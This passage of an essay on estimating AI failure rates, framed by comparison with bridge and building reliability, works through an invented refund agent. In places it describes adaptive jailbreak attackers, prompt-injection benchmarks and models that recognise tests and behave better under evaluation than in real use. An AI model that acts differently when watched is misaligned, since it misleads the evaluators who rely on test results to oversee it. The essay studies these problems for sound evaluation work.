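The storms a structure faces don't depend on where it is weak. Engineers can therefore estimate the load distribution from weather records without knowing anything about the structure, then multiply the probability of each load by the probability that the structure fails under it. Traffic is a partial exception, because drivers of heavy trucks may choose a recently strengthened bridge, but this change is slow and visible.

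People who use an AI system see its answers and change their next request, and attackers do so deliberately. By Angell and colleagues' estimates for one harmful request, an attacker who repeats the original wording 1,000 times has about a 5 in a billion chance of succeeding at least once. If the attacker repeats a better wording the same number of times, and that wording works 1.5 times in 1,000, the chance is 78%.

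Successful attacks also spread. Suppose a product fails on 1 request in 10,000, and someone publishes a prompt that works half the time. If that prompt grows to 0.1% of traffic, it adds 5 failures per 10,000 requests, and the overall rate rises to about 6 in 10,000. The model has not changed, and the original estimate may have been accurate for the original users.

Evaluators can respond by testing with attackers who also adapt. They might give 20 independent teams a week each to cause a failure. If none succeeds, a uniform prior gives a 95% upper bound of 13% on the chance that another such team would. The evidence amounts to 20 trials, even if the teams sent a million prompts between them, because the claim is about attackers rather than prompts. The bound applies only to teams with similar skill and time.

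Benchmarks make models easier to compare. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on the security company Gray Swan's benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. This is good evidence that Mythos 5 resists the benchmark's attacks better than its predecessors do, but weaker evidence about how well it will resist attacks that people design after studying it.

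Developers, unlike bridge owners, can limit the number of attempts. With the better wording above, blocking an account after ten tries would cut its chance of success from 78% to 1.5%, but an attacker with a hundred accounts would still have a 78% chance.

### A new model after 57 days

The Old Ada Bridge corroded over decades of service, but a measurement from one year was still a fair guide to the next. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, 2026 (*Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table*, 2026), and its *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Opus 5, is dated July 24, 57 days later. An evaluator on that schedule would need about 530 failure-free runs a day to bound each version's failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

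Evidence from the previous version can help if the evaluator discounts it. If 10,000 failure-free runs of the old model each count as a tenth of a new run, 3,000 failure-free runs of the new model give an upper bound on the failure rate of 7.5 in 10,000 instead of 10 in 10,000. But the evaluator chooses a tenth by judging how much retraining changed the model, and cannot confirm that judgment from the runs.

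Heidari and colleagues' results for Olmo 3, an open model with published training stages, show how hard that judgment is. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the internal direction that separated tests from conversations was almost identical after each of the last three stages, but the share of answers with signs of test awareness rose from 3.4% to 3.8% and then to 6.1%.

Developers also judge a new model's risk by comparing it with older models. In the card for Opus 5, Anthropic notes that it had assessed an earlier model, Fable 5, as posing very low alignment risk, and reports that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. In the later card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low, because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. A comparison with an earlier model is only as reliable as the assessment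 of that model, which may change.

AI systems are in some ways easier to test than bridges. The weights of a fixed version do not corrode and are identical in every copy. An evaluator can make a copy fail a thousand times without damaging the product, whereas an engineer can test a bridge to collapse only once. Between updates, evidence about the model itself can therefore be better than any evidence an engineer has about a bridge. The model's instructions, tools and users may still change, so evaluators should rerun a fixed set of tests regularly and after every update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* offers a tool for this, though it calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument".

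### What the logs leave out

Data from real use can help with all of these problems because they come from the real system and its actual users, but they are often less detailed than test data. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated how much the missing detail can matter.

Their example is a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which repeatedly decides whether to allow the planned movement or intervene. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. A detailed log records which failure occurred, while a coarse log records only that the monitor failed.

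The assessor in the example is 90% sure beforehand that the monitor fails at most about once in 9 billion decisions, and certain that neither type of failure is rarer than once in a million billion. Salako and Muhammad then apply conservative Bayesian inference, taking the worst prior that fits these beliefs. As long as nothing fails, both logs support exactly the same claim. A single failure after about 900 billion successful decisions changes this. The monitor must then run without failure for long enough to restore the assessor's confidence to 95%:

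| What the assessor knows | Further failure-free decisions needed |
|---|---|
| A failure occurred, type unknown | About 10 billion |
| The type of failure, and that neither type can be rarer than the stated limit | About 10 trillion |
| The type of failure, but a good monitor might never fail in one of the two ways | No number is enough |

Knowing which type of mistake occurred makes the assessor less confident in the monitor. In the worst case, nearly all of a good monitor's rare failures are of the other type, so seeing this mistake is strong evidence that the monitor is not a good one. The coarse log does not distinguish the two types, so an assessor who uses it can be a thousand times too optimistic, even with a method designed to be pessimistic.

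Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every combination of failure types that fits the log and reporting the lowest. Two failures of unknown type could be two needless interventions, two missed dangers or one of each, which requires three calculations. An AI evaluator can do the same with a log that records two failures by an agent but not whether each was a data leak or a file deletion.

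The reliability targets in the example are illustrative, and the priors are deliberately extreme. The study also considers only missing failure types. It assumes that the labels are correct, which is hard to ensure when the monitor intervenes. If the car brakes and no crash follows, someone has to work out whether it would have crashed otherwise. A filter that blocks an agent's action creates the same difficulty. Salako and Muhammad add that the results apply only between significant software updates or changes in driving conditions, unless the assessor uses extended methods that allow for them.

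### Assumptions and available checks

| Assumption | Engineering basis | AI counterpart | Available check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law links test conditions to failure | Mechanics, with parts and materials that laboratories have tested to failure | Statistical trends and partial readings of internal activations | Hold back the most extreme cases and see whether the method predicts them; sample from real use to avoid extrapolating |
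| The object does not react to the test | A bridge responds only to forces and masses, which the model can include | Models recognize some tests and may behave better in them | Compare failure rates in tests and in monitored use; repeat tests while steering against awareness |
| Loads do not adapt to the structure | Wind and earthquakes do not seek out weak members | Users learn what works, and attackers search for failures | Test with adaptive attackers and count each attacker as one trial; limit attempts; track changes in requests |
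| The object changes slowly | Corrosion and wear usually take years | Developers replace or retrain models within months | Record the exact version; rerun a fixed test set after every update; discount older evidence |
| Records describe failures in enough detail | Engineers can inspect cracks and measure deformations | Logs may omit the type of failure, and filters hide what would have happened | Log the type, version and settings; if the type is missing, report the worst case that fits the log |

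## Working one evaluation through to a decision

The agent and test results in this section are invented. The agent handles refunds for a company that expects to give it a million tasks a month, and it fails when it pays the wrong person. Evaluators drew 3,000 tasks at random from the expected mix, ran each once and found no failures. They trust the judge, which compares each payment with the company's records.

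With a uniform prior, 3,000 runs without a failure give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which would mean about 1,000 wrong payments a month. The results are also consistent with a rate of 1 in 100,000, or ten a month. The company has to decide whether to release the agent, test it further or release it gradually.

### What the predecessor's record is worth

The previous version of the agent made 2 wrong payments in 20,000 runs. The evaluators can add these results to the new ones in full, or give each old run a tenth of the weight of a new one. With the reduced weight, the old record counts as 0.2 failures in 2,000 runs, which works because the parameters of a beta distribution don't have to be whole numbers.

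| Weight of the old runs | Posterior | Mean, per 10,000 tasks | 95% upper bound, per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1, 3,001) | 3.3 | 10 |
| One-tenth | Beta(1.2, 5,000.8) | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| Full | Beta(3, 22,999) | 1.3 | 2.7 |

Counting the predecessor's runs at full weight cuts the bound by almost three-quarters without any new runs. The discount also applies to the old failures, which is too lenient if faults tend to survive retraining better than good behavior does. If the evaluators count both failures in full but the successes at a tenth, the bound rises to 12.6 in 10,000, which is higher than if they had ignored the predecessor.

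In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) note that the international safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. They consider this too strict, since small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability, and look for arguments that a new system is no worse than the old one. One of their examples adds an independent safety monitor to an existing system. If the monitor can only prevent failures, the new system fails on a subset of the old system's failures, so the old record is a conservative guide to the new system's reliability. This argument would apply to the refund agent if the new version were the same model with an added check on payments. It would not cover a retrained model, which can fail on tasks that the old one handled correctly.

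*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses a stated degree of belief instead of the weight. In its example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer driving, and an assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. Under the worst prior that fits the assessor's beliefs, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. This ratio is close to a tenth, but it doesn't justify a weight of a tenth for the refund agent, because the car's software stayed the same and the figure depends on the beliefs chosen for the example. The benefit also levels off as winter scenarios accumulate, whereas a fixed weight lets a long enough old record outweigh any number of new runs.

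### What the other methods would add

The company could buy 3,000 more runs for about $5,500. If the runs used random tasks and none failed, the bound from the new agent's runs alone would fall from 10 to 5 in 10,000.

A surrogate could instead pick the riskiest tenth of tasks for those runs. For one model in Broadwater and Broadwater's experiment, the top-ranked tenth of prompts contained about a quarter of the missed failures. If the same holds here, tasks in that tenth fail 2.5 times as often as random ones, so each clean run there counts as 2.5 random runs and the bound falls to 2.9 in 10,000. The new agent has no failures for a surrogate to learn from, so the ranking would have to come from the predecessor or other agents. If the ranking were useless, each run would count as only one random run.

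The evaluators could learn much more by extrapolating. With access to token probabilities, they could estimate how likely the agent was to enter a wrong account number in each tested task, then fit a line through the ten highest estimates and extend it. If the line matched the one in the earlier example, the average failure rate would be 1.3 in a million, or about one wrong payment a month. This assumes that the line holds beyond the tested tasks and that wrong account numbers are the only cause of wrong payments.

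Strigini (2025) shows how much a little doubt about an assumption matters. Someone who is 90% sure of a rate of 1 in 10 million, but thinks it could otherwise be 1 in 100, should expect about 1 in 1,000. For the refund agent, suppose the evaluators are 90% sure of the extrapolation and fall back on the original bound if it is wrong:

$$0.9 \times 0.0000013 + 0.1 \times 0.001 \approx 0.0001$$

The expected rate is then about 1 in 10,000, nearly 80 times the extrapolated one, and almost all of it comes from doubt about whether such lines hold for agents. Evidence that they do would change the estimate much more than improving the fit of the line, which would hardly affect it.

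Importance sampling would estimate the failure probability of each task, if the altered agent fails in the same ways as the original. Running each of 100 tasks 500 times would cost about $92,000. Even with perfect estimates for 100 random tasks, the sample could miss a dangerous kind of task that makes up as much as 3% of use. The method is better suited to a few tasks that the company already worries about, such as refunds to a recently changed account.

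### The ledger

The table assumes that the company does 3,000 more runs in the riskiest tenth of tasks and sees no failures. Each row starts from the bound in the row above. The last row assumes that the agent recognizes 80% of tests and fails half as often in those, which multiplies the bound by 1.7.

| Entry | Upper bound, per 10,000 tasks | Wrong payments a month, at most | Source of the change |
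|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 runs without a failure | 10 | 1,000 | Data |
| Predecessor's record at one-tenth weight | 6.7 | 670 | Assumption: the weight, applied to data on another system |
| 3,000 further runs, counted as random ones | 4.2 | 420 | Data |
| Extra credit for testing the riskiest tenth | 2.7 | 270 | Assumption: that tenth contains a quarter of the failures |
| Evaluation awareness | 4.5 | 450 | Assumption, which raises the bound |

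Extrapolation and importance sampling do not appear because extrapolation gives an estimate with no reliable upper bound and importance sampling covers only the tasks the evaluators chose.

The new agent's 6,000 runs alone would have lowered the bound from 10 to 5 in 10,000. The predecessor and the ranking lower it further, to 2.7. For a reader who rejects both, the bound is 5, or 8.3 after the correction for awareness. That correction is the least certain entry. If the agent never failed in tests it recognized, the multiplier would be 5 and the final bound 13.5, higher than before the extra runs.

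### How engineers set a target

A structural engineer can compare a calculated failure probability with a published target. The European standard *EN 1990* (2005) recommends minimum values of a reliability index $\beta$ that depend on the consequences of failure. The corresponding failure probability is $\Phi(-\beta)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Type of structure | Index over 50 years | Failure probability over 50 years |
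|---|---|---|
| Farm buildings, greenhouses | 3.3 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Homes and offices | 3.8 | 7 in 100,000 |
| Grandstands, concert halls | 4.3 | 9 in a million |

*EN 1990* describes these probabilities as "only notional values" for calibrating the code and comparing structures. They need not match how often buildings actually fail, which depends heavily on human error that the calculation leaves out. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2024) adds that engineers' models contain hidden safety, such as simplified load patterns that err on the safe side. Gross errors aside, observed failure rates therefore tend to be lower than calculated ones.

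A target also depends on the modeling choices used to set it. Suppose the load on the spring structure is the largest in 50 years. With a normal load distribution, the index after the vibration test is 3.84, which just meets the target for an office building. With a Gumbel distribution, it is about 2.65, well below the target. The evaluations behind *EN 1990*'s targets used normal distributions for variable loads for simplicity, even though the standard acknowledges that extreme value distributions would be more appropriate. An engineer who changes the distribution but keeps the target is therefore comparing the index with a target based on a different distribution.

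The targets come from experience and economics. Most of the safety factors in the Eurocodes, the European building standards, were set to match long-standing building practice. *Target Reliability*, from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, derives its values from costs and benefits. Its acceptable yearly failure probabilities run from about 1 in 1,000, where failure matters little and safety is expensive, to 1 in a million, where failure is serious and safety is cheap. Existing structures usually get a lower reliability target because strengthening them costs more than making a new structure safer.

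Meeting the code doesn't guarantee meeting the target either. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* reports that designs exceed the target on average, but their reliability varies widely and a non-negligible share fall below it.

Software is harder to fit into this system, even in industries with strict numerical targets. Aviation rules limit the probability of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour. But as Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini explain in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2022), Western regulators accept evidence of good development practice rather than asking for statistical proof that software meets that figure. Britain's nuclear regulator wants both good practice and independent checks that include statistical testing, usually for systems with less extreme targets.

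A notional target for AI agents could still be useful if everyone calculated the rate with the same task mix, judge, prior and correction for awareness. The rates would then give a consistent ranking of agents even if their absolute values were wrong. Engineers know from a long record of structures that stood up that designs meeting their notional targets are acceptable in practice, but AI developers have no comparable record.

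### Numerical thresholds for AI systems

Some numerical criteria exist for AI systems, but the clearest published examples are pass marks for tests. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) contains two, quoted in a critical post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI's models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, and should be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. The post calls these thresholds nearly meaningless as evidence of safety. It also objects that xAI played down a coding model's MASK results because of the model's intended use, although the criterion makes no exception for coding models. xAI has since revised its policy, most recently in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dated June 30.

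China's national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025) took effect on November 1, 2025. According to the website Tech Jacks Solutions, it requires a generative AI service to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of 1,000 test questions and to correctly refuse at least 95% of 300 questions that it should not answer. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it becomes binding in practice when regulators refer to it in enforcement. The introduction to the English translation of *Cybersecurity Technology* by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, questions how enforceable the stricter measures are when companies compete so hard and replace models so quickly.

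These percentages can't be compared directly with the refund agent's bound, because the test questions are much riskier than those in ordinary use. The samples are also too small to estimate the rates of rare failures. A service that correctly refuses 94% of such questions, just short of the requirement, has about a 28% chance of passing a test of 300 questions. Even if a service refuses all 300, the result shows only that its failure rate on such questions is probably below 1%.

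The refund company couldn't work out from either document's pass marks how many wrong payments a month are acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) covers the setting of risk criteria, among other subjects. For now, the company has to choose its own limit, and it can base that limit on costs, as structural engineers sometimes do. In its simplest form, the Joint Research Centre's rule is to minimize the cost of a design plus the probability of failure times the cost of failure, subject to a separate limit where people could be hurt.

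### More test runs or a staged release

The same comparison helps the company choose between testing and a limited release. A test run costs $1.84 and cannot misdirect a real payment. A live task costs nothing extra if the company would process the refund anyway, but it may go wrong. At the original bound of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss per live task is at most a thousandth of the cost of a wrong payment. Live tasks are therefore a cheaper source of evidence than test runs if a wrong payment costs less than about $1,840. At a bound of 1 in 10,000, this break-even cost rises to $18,400. Checking live payments also costs money, which lowers the break-even cost and favors testing.

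Live tasks also come from real users, so they give the agent less evidence that it is being tested. Staged release suits failures that the company can detect quickly and reverse. If a wrong payment took months to detect, the company would expand the release before it had the evidence.

If the company can tolerate ten wrong payments per stage, dividing ten by the bound gives a first stage of 10,000 tasks, or 1% of a month's work. The next stage depends on the results of the first.

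| Wrong payments in the first 10,000 live tasks | New bound, per 10,000 tasks | Size of the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 43,000 tasks |
| 1 | 3.6 | 27,000 tasks |
| 5 | 8.1 | 12,000 tasks |

These figures use only the new agent's original 3,000 runs and the live tasks, counted equally. To handle a million tasks a month with no more than ten wrong payments, the agent needs a bound of 1 in 100,000, which requires about 300,000 tasks without a failure. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the agent will never qualify, but this will become clear after a few failures in the staged release, instead of a hundred a month at full volume.

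### Confidence bootstrapping

Some failures are so serious that a company cannot tolerate even one, such as an agent emptying the company's bank account. Bishop and colleagues developed a method for this case, which they call confidence bootstrapping, with self-driving vehicles in mind. A small amount of safe operation justifies a somewhat larger amount, which justifies more.

The assessor first states a probability $P_p$ that the system will never fail in the relevant way. The method then takes the worst prior that fits this statement and calculates how much further the system can operate, as a multiple $k$ of its operation so far, before the chance of a failure exceeds a chosen limit. If the assessor wants 95% confidence in no failures and starts with a $P_p$ of 92%, $k$ is 5, so after 3,000 clean tasks the refund agent could do another 15,000. If those were also clean, it could do 90,000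 more.

The table uses Bishop and colleagues' values of $k$ for 95% confidence at each stage. The last column gives the number of stages until the agent has done a million tasks in total.

| Initial belief that the agent will never fail this way | Multiple $k$ | First stage | Stages to a million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 5 | 15,000 tasks | 4 |
| 82% | 1 | 3,000 tasks | 9 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 600 tasks | 32 |
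| 7% | 0.04 | 120 tasks | 149 |

The result depends heavily on the initial belief. In the first row, the worst-case chance of a serious failure stays below 8% however long the agent operates, because the assessor began 92% sure that it would never happen. Bishop and colleagues likewise point out that confidence in far more operation than anyone has observed has to come mostly from confidence held beforehand.

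They doubt that such a belief is reasonable for a complex self-driving system but consider it plausible for a simple safety monitor in a controlled setting. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) likewise recommends pairing machine learning with conventional safety systems that engineers can verify. For the refund agent, this could be a payment system that rejects any transfer above $500, whatever the agent requests. A company can inspect and test that rule much more thoroughly than it can a language model.

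Growth also uses up the permitted operation faster. With a fixed fleet and a $k$ of 5, a year of safe driving supports five more years. If the manufacturer adds vehicles at a constant rate, that year supports only about 1.45 more, because each later year contains more driving. Software can spread much faster than cars, so an AI developer has to cap the number of tasks as well as set a date for the next review.

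The method also assumes that the system and its use stay the same, or that the developer can show that any change did not make the system less safe. A single failure removes all the confidence built up so far. Bishop and colleagues accept this for early operation, when a failure would be a strong warning, but say the method needs extending for large fleets, which will eventually have accidents even if they are acceptably safe.

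### What to ask of a reported failure rate

A reader needs enough detail to recalculate the rate and to tell whether it applies to the intended use:

- the definition of failure, the unit (query, step or task), and the numbers of failures and runs behind any percentage
- the source of the tasks and how their mix compares with real use
- the number of different tasks, and how many times the evaluators ran each
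- the exact model version, instructions, tools and sampling settings, with the test dates
- the judge's rates of missed failures and false alarms, measured on outputs like those in the test
- the prior, with the result under at least one other reasonable prior
- any evidence from earlier versions, its weight, and the result with that weight set to zero
- the assumption behind any extrapolation or reweighting, and how the method performed where someone could check it by counting
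- how often the model recognized the tests, how the evaluators measured this, and whether they corrected for it
- for data from real use, the type of each failure and enough of the input to review it later. Salako and Muhammad describe logs that keep this for every decision, along with the software version and operating conditions.

Even a complete report can contain an estimate that rests mainly on its prior. A quick test is to discard half of the new runs and recalculate the bound, which should roughly double if it is based on those runs alone.

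| Basis of the refund agent's bound | With 3,000 new runs | With 1,500 new runs | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| New runs only | 10 in 10,000 | 20 in 10,000 | 100% |
| Predecessor at one-tenth weight | 6.7 in 10,000 | 9.6 in 10,000 | 43% |
| Predecessor at full weight | 2.7 in 10,000 | 2.9 in 10,000 | 7% |

In the last row, half of the new agent's tests barely change the bound, so it mostly describes the old agent. Other signs of this problem are an upper bound far below three divided by the number of clean runs, a large change when the evaluator switches between two ordinary priors, and a claim about millions of future tasks based on a few thousand past ones. With importance sampling, the evaluator should also remove the response with the largest weight and check whether the estimate collapses, which would mean it depended on that one sampled response.
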